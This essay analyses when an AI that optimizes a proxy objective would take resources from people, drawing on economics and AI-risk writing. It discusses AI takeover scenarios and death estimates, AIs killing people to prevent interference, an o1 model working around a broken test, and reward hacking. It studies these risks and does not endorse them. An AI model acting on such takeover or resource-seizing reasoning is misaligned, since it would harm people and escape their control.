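- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan doesn't assign to those regions.

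Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any additional resources from region i. Suppose there is a cheap lunch in region i and a plan for the other regions such that:

1. the cheap lunch is compatible with the plan;
2. the cheap lunch produces the additional resources that the plan needs, by the time it needs them;
3. the plan yields more than u.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes at least one action there that produces new resources. This is because a strategy with only null actions in region i gets at most u from the other regions, while combining the cheap lunch with the plan gets more than u. Region i adds the same constant value to both totals.

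The third condition means that resources from the region are worth something elsewhere, so it serves much the same purpose as the assumption that C is strictly increasing. A related theorem omits this condition and requires only a cheap lunch that is compatible with some optimal strategy. It concludes only that at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region; others may leave the region alone, which corresponds to a flat h.

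This theorem is in one respect easier to apply than Theorem 1 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, because its conditions concern one region at a time. We can ask whether they hold in a given place without assuming that all attributes compete everywhere. But its conclusion is much weaker, since a single resource-producing action could be putting a solar panel on a roof, which might leave the people in the house no worse off.

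The formal definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than the paper's example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and return it later, would suggest. Under the definition, the agent must still have all its original resources after every step, so the panels qualify only if one step covers both making them and recovering that energy. A war that permanently destroys some of the agent's equipment doesn't qualify, even if the agent ends up with more than it started with. The theorem doesn't establish what the agent does in such cases.

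The model treats every resource as rival because the agent has to divide its pool among the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow the pool to include technology, but a technique assigned to one region can't be used in another during the same step unless the pool contains a second copy. Letting the agent use one technique everywhere would make the theorem's conditions easier to meet, so treating technology as rival is a simplification that doesn't help the theorem's critics.

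### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy example, the Bit Universe, to get from one action in a region to a region stripped of its resources. Each region is a row of m places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region, and one region has a weight of zero. If the other regions start with a total of at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in the zero-weight region.

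Suppose the zero-weight region has four bits and the other regions, each with a weight of 1, contain ten zeros. If the agent leaves the zero-weight region alone, it has to burn five of the ten zeros to change the other five, and it scores 5. If it burns the four bits, it can use their energy to change four zeros. It then burns three of the remaining six to change the other three, and it scores 7.

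A positive weight doesn't protect a region either. At most one 0 remains in such a region, because with two 0s the agent could burn one and turn the other into a 1. Suppose people have stored a poem there as a pattern of 0s and 1s. Depending on the weight, the agent either burns the pattern or overwrites it with 1s. Copies in other regions don't save the poem, because the agent has a use for every carrier.

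The example shows how a nonrival good can disappear when all its possible carriers are rival. But this result follows from assuming that every bit is fuel, that all bits yield the same amount of energy, and that burning one takes no resources. Outside the example, fuel varies in quality, and people may defend it.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The physicist Frank Tipler objected that space has so much matter and energy that a powerful AI wouldn't bother with Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with access to the asteroids can take their resources and Earth's too. It has a reason to leave Earth alone only if taking Earth's resources would use up more resources than it gained. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things. By these figures, burning everything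 alive on a piece of land yields as much energy as about ten days of the sunlight that falls there, so the lasting gain would come from the sunlight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar reply in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth…* (2024). He was answering advocates of rapid AI development who argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagines it building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical layer of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. It would have to leave a hole in the shell to spare Earth.

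The size of that sacrifice follows from two lengths. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, at a distance d of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. By the time sunlight gets that far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The share that Earth intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he could easily afford it. In the same way, a superintelligence that places no value on anything living on Earth has no reason to accept even a tiny loss of energy.

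When competition is this weak, the effort of making a change can sometimes protect an attribute, but it offers little protection here. The collectors that fill the hole should take about as much effort to build per unit of energy as the rest of the shell. So if the shell is worth building, filling the hole is too, unless people on Earth can make that much harder.

The argument also assumes that the superintelligence wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky says it would if its objective has many parts and at least one of them can always improve a little with more energy. He expects companies to build systems like this because they earn more from systems that work tenaciously on hard problems. His evidence is an OpenAI test of o1, a model released in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The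 model found another opening, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. This shows persistence in finishing a task, but it isn't evidence that the model would have had any use for more resources afterward.

A system whose objective is fully satisfied by a fixed amount of energy wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's condition. He replies that such a system might still build a successor that maximizes, because that would also satisfy its objective. This shows only that the objective permits building a maximizer, not that the system is likely to build one.

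### Whether slight concern would be enough

The best-known reply is that a superintelligence would take the sunlight if it were completely indifferent to people, but that it would not be completely indifferent. If sparing people takes almost no resources, a system needs to care about them only a little to do it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's essay attributes this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and says that another researcher, Carl Shulman, largely agrees.

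Keeping people alive would take even less of the Sun's energy than sparing Earth's sunlight. MIRI's essay puts the power consumption of a human body at 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. The energy actually needed would be higher, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them and people need much more than food.

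In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the total resources AIs would lose by keeping people alive. He thinks most of the loss would come from delay, because AIs that were expanding their industry as fast as possible would have to slow down. The delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people alive only as computer emulations of their brains might use about a trillionth.

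Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a theorem that shows when such slight concern starts to matter. Let Δu be the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the agent's utility. If the agent gains more than Δu by using the region's resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. If the gain is smaller, the theorem doesn't guarantee this. For an agent whose utility is proportional to its energy, filling the hole in the Dyson shell adds about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, so a Δu above that amount is enough to remove the guarantee. Whether such a small weight is still enough as the agent's resources grow depends on the form of its objective.

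Greenblatt and Yudkowsky therefore agree on much of the argument. Greenblatt also expects everyone to die if AIs hold effectively all the power and have no motive to keep humans alive, not even payment from others. They disagree about how likely such a motive is. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small one, and about a 20% chance that a small one would fail to save people. A commenter on his notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. These numbers are personal judgments about systems that don't exist yet, so the gap between them mostly reflects how little evidence there is.

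Slight concern for people could fail to keep them alive in several ways. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or might be racing other AIs and unable to wait. It might also never get around to such a minor goal, just as large organizations neglect things they would do if they took no effort. In the LessWrong discussion, another reader distinguishes caring a little from caring enough. If AIs were taking Earth apart, air and food would have to be manufactured at high cost, and an AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival wouldn't pay for them.

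An AI might also care about the wrong thing. A system that valued something about human minds might fill its computers with fragments of human thought rather than look after existing people. The Bit Universe has a simple version of this problem, since the agent values the region where people keep their poem and overwrites the poem with 1s.

Readers also disputed the comparison with Arnault. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that humanity would be only one of many possible causes. If each cause received Earth's share of the Sun's output, about 2.2 billion of them would use up all of that output. Another reader objected that humanity is asking only to keep what it already has. People usually grant that more readily than a gift,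 but a maximizer would give up the same resources either way.

### Trade and conflict

Even a completely indifferent system might leave people alone if it gained more by trading with them than by taking their resources. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser expect the benefits of trade and cooperation to make powerful AIs behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent in their model trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking, which they think will be true only while the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

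Economists have a well-known argument that trade benefits even very unequal partners, called the law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

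Freedonia makes both goods faster than Sylvania, but it still saves an hour by making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs and trading 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Sylvania saves five hours.

The calculation depends on the assumption that Sylvania's workers will survive and keep their land. Freedonia gains only one hour of labour from the trade. If it could easily seize Sylvania's land and save two hours by farming it, it would gain more than it does by trading. In Yudkowsky's example, the work of many horses was worth less than their feed after cars arrived, and owners sent them to glue factories. A superintelligence might likewise get more from Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it. Comparative advantage lets both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to live on.

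Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people because it expected to meet aliens who would pay for their survival. That would work only if such aliens existed and the AI took the possibility seriously.

People can also make their resources harder to take by defending them. If taking them would mean a damaging fight, a system may do better to trade or to get its energy elsewhere. But the prospect of a fight can also give the system a reason to kill people whose land and sunlight it doesn't need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt's picture of people dying as a side effect of industrial growth, arguing that they would fight back. He expects an AI takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with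 human extinction.

Greenblatt includes deaths from the takeover itself in his estimates. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of all people on average. Overall, he guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Some of these deaths would happen even if people and AIs had no resources to compete over, because an AI might kill people to stop them from interfering.

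### Lowering something and making it harder to get

The claim that an AI will take resources from people can mean that maximizing what its objective measures reduces what the objective leaves out, or that it makes what is left out harder for people to increase. The matter-and-energy argument supports the second meaning more strongly.

Suppose a town has 10 units of electricity. Its hospital uses 2 units, and an AI system takes the 8 spare units to make paper clips. The hospital runs as before, so the level of medical care hasn't fallen. But the town could once have run five such hospitals, and now it can run only one. If the system also takes the last 2 units, the level of care falls too.

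We have no general reason to expect optimizing X to lower an arbitrary quantity Y that nobody is trying to control, such as the number of round stones on a beach. Any such reason would apply equally to minus Y, and the two can't both fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this symmetry by assuming that a higher level of each attribute always requires more capacity. But people have worked to raise many of the quantities they value, so a system that rearranges the world without regard for those quantities is more likely to lower them than to raise them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't represent Y becoming harder for others to raise, because only the robot acts in it.

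For the same reason, people could survive and still lose nearly all their ability to shape their future. This would happen, for example, if AIs kept them alive in a shelter while using the rest of Earth for industry.

However, we can't always tell which of an AI's options would most reduce other people's choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But the paper adds that this claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. If an AI must choose between more computers and more political allies, for example, neither option may give it more power in every respect.

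Nonrival goods can be an exception even to the claim that taking resources makes things harder for others. A system that uses a mathematical theorem leaves it just as available to everyone else, and a system that proves and publishes new theorems makes mathematical knowledge easier to get. But the computers and electricity it uses are rival. If its demand raises their prices, mathematicians at a university may prove fewer theorems of their own, even though they have more published ones to read.

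## Goods and harms that are produced together

A farmer who keeps more sheep to sell more wool also produces more mutton. Wool and mutton don't compete for the farmer's grass, because the same animals turn the same grass into both. Economists call it joint production when one activity yields two or more outputs. Joint production can protect something that an objective omits, since a system that maximized wool would also produce a great deal of mutton. But the second output can be a harm, such as manure that washes into a river.

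### Fixed and variable proportions

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) describes wool-growing districts of Australia where mutton was once very cheap. Farmers exported the wool but had to sell the meat at home, where few people wanted it, so the price of the wool had to cover almost the whole cost of the flock. If an AI system had run those farms with a proxy that counted only wool, h would have risen with the amount of mutton, because more wool required more sheep.

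Some joint products come in fixed proportions. Suppose every bullock yields one carcass and one hide. A system that maximizes beef then also produces as many hides as it can, but it has no reason to keep them, and it will burn them if that is cheaper than storing them. Marshall wrote that producers have a reason to change the amount of a by-product unless it is worthless and costs nothing to remove, and he thought such cases were exceptional.

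Producers can usually vary the proportions of goods that are produced together. When England began to import wool, breeders developed sheep that put on good meat early, even though the wool got somewhat worse. Marshall expected that if straw became worthless, farmers would try harder to grow wheat with more ear and less stalk. Adding sheep increases both wool and mutton, but changing the breed can increase one at the expense of the other. An AI system that can change how goods are produced therefore has more ways to reduce what its proxy omits than one that can only expand existing production.

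Higher demand for one joint product increases the supply of the other if producers have time to adapt, but a sudden rise in demand can use up the source of both. English ironmakers once burned oak charcoal, while tanners used oak bark to make leather. The tanners petitioned the government to keep out foreign iron so that English ironmakers would keep buying oak and landowners would keep growing it. But Marshall adds that the ironmakers' demand for wood destroyed many forests, which could then no longer supply bark.

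### A feasible set in which each attribute helps the other

A small change to the constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example shows how far joint production protects an omitted attribute. Take two attributes, x and y, and subtract a term from the sum of their squares:

x² + y² − 2ρxy ≤ 100.

The proxy is x and the omitted attribute is y. Both have a floor of 0, and true utility is x + y. The number ρ lies between −1 and 1, and when it is positive, having some of one attribute makes the other easier to provide.

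If ρ is 0, the robot ends at (10, 0), as Theorem 1 predicts. If ρ is 0.5, the highest x attainable at each level of y is

h(y) = 0.5y + √(100 − 0.75y²).

This equals 10 when y is 0, rises to about 11.5 when y is about 5.8, and returns to 10 when y is 10. The robot therefore ends at about (11.5, 5.8). Cutting y to its lowest value would reduce the robot's score.

Theorem 1 fails here because C doesn't always increase with y. Its derivative with respect to y is 2y − 2ρx, which is negative whenever y is less than ρx. At (10, 0), for example, raising y to 1 lowers C by 9, and the robot can use that slack to raise x. At (11.5, 5.8), lowering y by a small amount ε raises C by ε², which leaves no slack for raising x, so the exchange that proves Theorem 1 isn't available.

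The floor also no longer affects where the robot ends up. With a floor of −100, the robot would still end at (11.5, 5.8), so the unlimited loss of Theorem 2 can't happen.

As in the earlier hump-shaped example, the robot stops short of the best outcome for people. Its state has a total of 17.3, while the best outcome, (10, 10), has a total of 20. The two attributes compete when y is above 5.8. A robot that starts at (2, 8) and leaves y alone for as long as it can first raises x to 11.2, for a total of 19.2. It then cuts y from 8 to 5.8 to gain the last 0.3 of x. People who start at (9, 9), with a total of 18, end up worse off than they began.

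The size of the shortfall depends on ρ:

| ρ | Where the robot ends | Its total | Best state | Best total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (10, 0) | 10 | (5.8, 5.8) | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | (10, 0) | 10 | (7.1, 7.1) | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | (11.5, 5.8) | 17.3 | (10, 10) | 20 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | (22.9, 20.6) | 43.6 | (22.4, 22.4) | 44.7 | 1.1 |

The shortfall approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. It is also fairly small when ρ is −0.5, because each attribute then makes the other harder to provide. Even the best state has little of either, so people lose less when the robot gives up y entirely. A small shortfall is therefore not evidence that the robot has preserved the omitted attribute.

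### A worker with two tasks

The same question arises when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) ask how the employer should pay that worker. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

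Let t₁ be the effort a teacher puts into basic skills, which the tests measure, and t₂ the effort put into higher-order thinking, which they don't. The teacher's personal cost of this effort is c(t₁, t₂). (Holmstrom and Milgrom call it C, but a lower-case c keeps it apart from the constraint function.) The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of t₁. The teacher raises each effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns. If both efforts are above zero, this means

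c₁ = α and c₂ = 0,

where c₁ and c₂ are the marginal costs of the two efforts. The second equation has a zero because nobody pays for t₂. Teachers may still put some effort into it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point.

Solving the two equations for a small increase in the bonus gives the response of the unmeasured effort:

change in t₂ per unit of α = −c₁₂ / (c₁₁c₂₂ − c₁₂²).

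Here c₁₁ and c₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with more of that task, and c₁₂ is the rate at which more of one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The denominator is positive because the cost function is convex. A bonus on basic skills therefore reduces the teaching of higher-order thinking, t₂, if c₁₂ is positive (the tasks are substitutes in cost) and increases it if c₁₂ is negative (they are complements in cost). An economics textbook from Saylor Academy gives the same rule, that a stronger incentive for one activity raises its complements and lowers its substitutes.

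Suppose, for example, that the cost is

½(t₁² + t₂²) + γt₁t₂ − t₂,

with neither effort able to go below zero. The number γ is c₁₂. The last term gives the teacher an internalized weight of 1 on t₂, meaning that each unit of it is worth 1 to the teacher for its own sake. This table shows what happens when the school introduces a bonus of 2 on t₁:

| γ | The tasks are | Efforts (t₁, t₂) with no bonus | Efforts with a bonus of 2 |
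|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | substitutes | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 0 | independent | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| −0.5 | complements | (0.67, 1.33) | (3.33, 2.67) |

The teacher cares equally about higher-order thinking in every row, but the same bonus eliminates it in the first row and doubles it in the last.

### How large the bonus should be

The best bonus depends on the same cross-effect. When the school can't measure t₂ at all and both efforts are above zero, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is

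α = (B₁ − B₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school values a little more t₁ and t₂. The ratio c₁₂/c₂₂ is the amount of t₂ that the teacher drops for each unit of t₁ that the bonus adds. The numerator is the value of a unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator accounts for risk. Test scores depend partly on luck, so a bonus makes the teacher's income uncertain, and the school has to compensate for that. The best bonus is smaller when the teacher dislikes risk more (a higher r), when the scores are noisier (a higher σ²) or when effort responds less to pay.

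In the teaching example, suppose that t₁ is worth 2 per unit to the school, t₂ is worth 1, and risk doesn't matter. The best bonus is then 2 if the tasks are independent, 1.5 if γ is 0.5, and 2.5 if γ is −0.5. With complements, the school pays more for basic skills than they are worth to it, because the bonus also increases higher-order thinking. If the tasks are strong enough substitutes, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a fine for good test scores. A teacher who could lower the scores without effort would do so to avoid the fine, so the school might do best to offer no bonus, even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

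The formula includes the cross-effect in the worker's cost but none in the employer's benefit. The incentive to produce an attribute the proxy omits therefore depends on whether producing the measured attribute makes it easier to produce, not on whether people need both. Two things can be far more valuable together without being any easier to produce together. A left shoe is nearly useless without a right one, but a shoemaker who earns a bonus only on left shoes has no reason to make right ones.

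### The assumption of one pool of attention

People usually cite Holmstrom and Milgrom for the prediction that paying for one task harms the others. Their main results do support this, but only under a much narrower cost function than the one above. They assume that a worker has one pool of attention and that the worker's cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. An hour is then equally tiring on either task, and each hour spent on one raises the marginal cost of the other.

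Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. With a fixed wage, the builder works as long as the work is pleasant and is willing to divide that time however the owner wants. With even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all of the effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the owner should pay a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

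This is very close to Theorem 1, because every unit of the unmeasured task takes something the measured task could use. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their assumption guarantees some shift of attention away from other tasks and rules out complementary activities. Their main results therefore aren't independent evidence that measured and unmeasured tasks usually compete. Economists have had to look for that evidence in field tests.

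Treating attention as a single pool is reasonable when tasks share a fixed number of hours and are otherwise unrelated, but less so when doing one task teaches the worker something useful for another. *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (Gibbs, 2021) adds this kind of learning to the theory. For example, a professor's research may make it easier to teach a difficult subject, and students' questions may suggest new research. A worker can then have a reason to do a task that contributes little directly to output. But in Gibbs's model, incentive pay still shifts effort from learning towards output. When a few tasks dominate the job, learning can also make the worker better at manipulating the measure.

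The choice of assumption also affects how to organize work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the tasks that are hard to measure to another. The employer can then offer the first worker a strong bonus without drawing attention away from the second worker's tasks. This protects the unmeasured tasks only if the two kinds of task were competing. In the teaching example, splitting the job between two teachers with the same tastes would remove the γ term, leaving basic skills (t₁) at 2 and higher-order thinking (t₂) at 1. If γ is 0.5, the split raises higher-order thinking from 0 to 1. If γ is −0.5, it reduces higher-order thinking from 2.67 to 1 and basic skills from 3.33 to 2.

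### Goods kept for their usefulness

An employer who cares only about output still has a reason to keep workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. Farmers have a similar reason to keep their animals healthy, and trucking companies to maintain their trucks. In these cases h is hump-shaped, because beyond some point further improvement takes more resources than it returns.

Marshall contrasted free people with machines, horses and slaves. If people were brought up to work on the same principles, he wrote, their earnings would just cover their own costs, including wear and tear. Usefulness alone can justify roughly this level of care. An owner who values a horse only for its work has reason to give it feed and rest, but not anything that benefits only the horse.

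The agricultural economist John McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, plots the welfare of farm animals against their productivity. The curve starts at point A, with animals in the wild. Domestication gives them food, shelter and protection from predators, so productivity and welfare rise together until welfare peaks at point B. After that, farmers can raise productivity only by reducing welfare. At point C, the animals are under so much stress that production collapses.

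McInerney's (2002) curve peaks at B, where welfare is highest, but h peaks where productivity is highest, just before the collapse at C. McInerney therefore expects farmers who place no value on welfare to operate as close to C as is prudent. The animals' usefulness protects only as much welfare as they need to keep producing, which can be far less than they had at B.

Near C, however, protecting welfare may require giving up little productivity. McInerney argues that as farming becomes more intensive, each further gain in productivity harms the animals more, so giving up the last few gains would help them a great deal. The ellipse has the same property. With ρ at 0.5, accepting 1% less than the maximum x allows y to rise from 5.8 to 7.1. McInerney roughly estimates that if better treatment raised a farm's costs by 10%, the price of food in shops would rise by about 2.5%, because the farm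 accounts for about a quarter of that price. His curve is a conceptual model that he didn't derive from data, so we can't use it to determine how close any farm is to C.

*Animal welfare and efficient farming* (2016) gives a more optimistic account of how much welfare a farm's own interests support. It says better treatment can increase profits in several ways, including fewer deaths, better health, less medication and higher prices. Fewer deaths increase profits even if no customer cares about animals, but higher prices depend on customers who care and can tell how a farm treats its animals. In that case, the proxy partly reflects welfare.

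### When a cheaper substitute appears

An agent that protects something only because it is useful will stop protecting it when it is no longer useful. Suppose a warehouse company maximizes profit, and its workers' health, y, can range from 0 to 10. Each unit of health adds 6 to profit, while keeping health at y costs y²/2. Profit is then 6y − y²/2, which peaks at 18 when y is 6, so the company keeps its workers in fairly good health without valuing their health for its own sake.

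Now suppose the company can buy a lifting machine that earns 18 on its own but makes strength and stamina less important, so that each unit of health adds only 2. Profit becomes 18 + 2y − y²/2, which peaks at 20 when y is 2, so the company buys the machine and cuts its spending on health. If an automatic warehouse that earns 21 with no workers then becomes available, the company stops spending on health. Its profit has risen from 18 to 20 to 21, while the level of health it pays for has fallen from 6 to 2 to 0. The workers' actual health may fall less if a new employer or a public health service takes over.

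The change can be sudden. If the automatic warehouse earned 17, the company would not use it, and health would stay at 6. If it earned 19, the company would switch to it and pay for no health care. Years of good treatment are therefore weak evidence about what a profit-maximizing company will do once a more profitable machine becomes available.

A substitute only has to replace what the well-being of a worker or an animal contributes to output, not the worker or animal itself. For example, a drug that keeps crowded chickens growing takes the place of the extra space that would have kept them healthy, so a farm that ignores welfare will crowd them more. McInerney also notes that concern for farm animals drops sharply once their lives have no further economic value, and that people readily poison animals whose economic value is negative, such as rats.

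Ownership also affects this kind of protection. A worker who earns a piece rate on a machine the employer owns may wear it out, because the employer bears the loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong bonuses work better when the worker owns the machine and so bears any fall in its value. The machine is equally useful in both cases, but its usefulness protects it only if whoever decides how to treat it has a stake in what it will produce later.

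### Harms that come with the product

A steelworks pollutes the air only because making steel also makes smoke. It gains nothing from dirty air, and clean air uses no ore, labour or land that the steelworks could otherwise use.

Suppose air quality, y, can range from 0 to 10, and each tonne of steel lowers it by half a unit. There is enough ore for 10 tonnes. The two limits are

x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 10 − x/2.

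A robot that maximizes steel makes 10 tonnes and leaves air quality (y) at 5. Air quality competes with steel in the sense that h falls as y rises above 5, because cleaner air would then require making less steel. But the robot has no reason to lower y further. Burning old tyres, for example, would make the air worse without producing more steel. If y were a park on land that the steelworks could use, the robot would keep taking land until the park was gone or the ore ran out.

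Extra ore doesn't protect air quality. If the robot gets enough ore for 20 tonnes of steel, it makes 20 tonnes and air quality falls to 0. Even a robot that needs only 10 tonnes leaves air quality at 5, however much ore it has. Extra land, however, would protect the park. Suppose each tonne of steel takes one hectare, and the steelworks and the park share 10 hectares. An order for 10 tonnes leaves no room for the park, but with 20 hectares the robot could fill the order and leave 10 for the park.

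To reduce the harm without making less steel, people have to change the process or clean up after it. A process that makes half as much smoke would leave air quality at 7.5 after 10 tonnes. Filters would also help, but they take money and labour, so clean air would then compete with steel for resources. A robot whose proxy omits air quality won't buy filters, however much money it has.

If ore is unlimited, only the second limit remains, which is equivalent to x + 2y ≤ 20. The left side increases with both attributes, so Theorem 1 applies and the robot reduces air quality to its minimum. The theorem therefore covers some harms that don't involve taking resources, and its conclusion doesn't imply that an AI system would have any use for the things it damages.

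Goods and harms can also be linked in the outputs of AI models. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, represent a model's output as a list of characteristics, some of which may be undesirable, such as invented facts. In one of their examples, the amount of a desirable characteristic can't exceed the combined amount of two undesirable ones, so the model can't produce the first without at least one of the others. In another, anything undesirable comes with at least as much of something desirable. Training can also create links, as when rewarding an AI system for one harmful behaviour makes others more common.

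Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan include a budget representing the computing power a model may use while answering. They prove that a larger budget scales up the outputs a designer can get from a single model but doesn't change the proportions available. If a model's answer has one unit of a bad characteristic for each unit of a good one, ten times the budget gives ten units of each. This follows from their assumption that the limits apply only to proportions, but a real model might make fewer mistakes with more time to check its work.

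They also show how a designer can break the link by combining answers. Suppose two copies of a model each produce one unit of the good characteristic, but each also produces a different bad one. Keeping only what the two answers share preserves the good characteristic and removes both bad ones, which neither copy could do alone. For example, someone who wants a list of real scientific papers could ask for two lists in different ways and keep only the papers on both. This works only if the copies make different mistakes, because a paper that both invent will stay on the list.

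## When greater capability enlarges what is feasible

A city whose income doubles can cut its parks' share of the budget from 4% to 3% and still spend 50% more on them. Visitors notice how well the parks are kept rather than their share of the budget. Similarly, a more capable AI system may devote only a tiny share of its resources to an attribute its proxy omits, yet that attribute may still rise because the system has more resources in total.

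Growth can't help in this way if the system gives no internalized weight to the omitted attribute and that attribute competes with the proxy at every level. By Theorem 1, a robot that maximizes x under the limit x + y ≤ B ends at (B, 0) whether B is 10 or 10 million.

### A budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, work out what happens when the internalized weight is above zero. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks, and they start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny:

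1. The AI's output has N attributes that matter, where N is at least two.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, where K < N.
3. The AI responds to the evaluation.
4. The AI divides a finite budget of effort, B, among the attributes.
5. The number of attributes grows much faster than the number of tools the AI can use.

Only their result about tools needs the fifth axiom. In the rest of the model, people value attribute i at wᵢ per unit, and the evaluation rewards each measured attribute at rᵢ per unit. Effort produces each attribute with diminishing returns. The AI behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the attributes, with these effective weights:

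- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured attribute
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an omitted one

The number λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and represents how far the evaluation, rather than people's own goals, drives the AI's behaviour. Researchers could estimate it by comparing what the AI does with and without evaluation. The internalized weight of an omitted attribute is (1 − λ)wᵢ.

According to Proposition 1, the AI never puts more effort into an omitted attribute than people would choose, and it puts in less whenever both amounts are above zero. People therefore get less total value than they could.

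The proof compares the ratio of effective to true weight across attributes, which is 1 − λ for omitted attributes and always higher for measured ones. If the AI spent more than the ideal amount on an omitted attribute, diminishing returns would make another unit of effort there less productive than in the ideal plan. The AI divides its effort so that one more unit adds the same amount to its objective everywhere, and the ratio for every other attribute is at least as high. It would therefore have to spend more than the ideal amount on all of them too, which would exceed the budget.

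For a worked example, take one measured attribute and one omitted one. An effort of e yields √e of either, people value both equally at 1 per unit, and the evaluation also rewards the measured one at 1. If λ is 0.9, the effective weights are 1 and 0.1. With square roots, the AI divides its budget in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the omitted attribute gets 1/101 of it. People would divide the budget equally, which at a budget of 100 gives each attribute a level of about 7.1. This table shows how the result depends on λ, including the limiting case of λ = 1, which Wang and Huang exclude:

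| λ | Omitted attribute's share of the budget | Its level at a budget of 100 | Its level at a budget of 10,000 | Growth in the budget needed to bring it to 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/5 | 4.5 | 44.7 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.9 | 1/101 | 1.0 | 9.95 | 50.5-fold |
| 0.99 | 1/10,001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | about 5,000-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no growth is enough |

Suppose people who have been dividing a budget of 100 equally hand it over to an AI with λ at 0.9. The total value falls from 14.1 to 10.9. It returns to 14.1 once the budget has grown by 67%, but the omitted attribute doesn't return to its old level until the budget has grown 50.5-fold. Someone who tracked only the total would think the problem was solved long before then. The AI also achieves only 77% of the best possible total at every budget, so the shortfall grows from 3.2 at a budget of 100 to 32 at a budget of 10,000.

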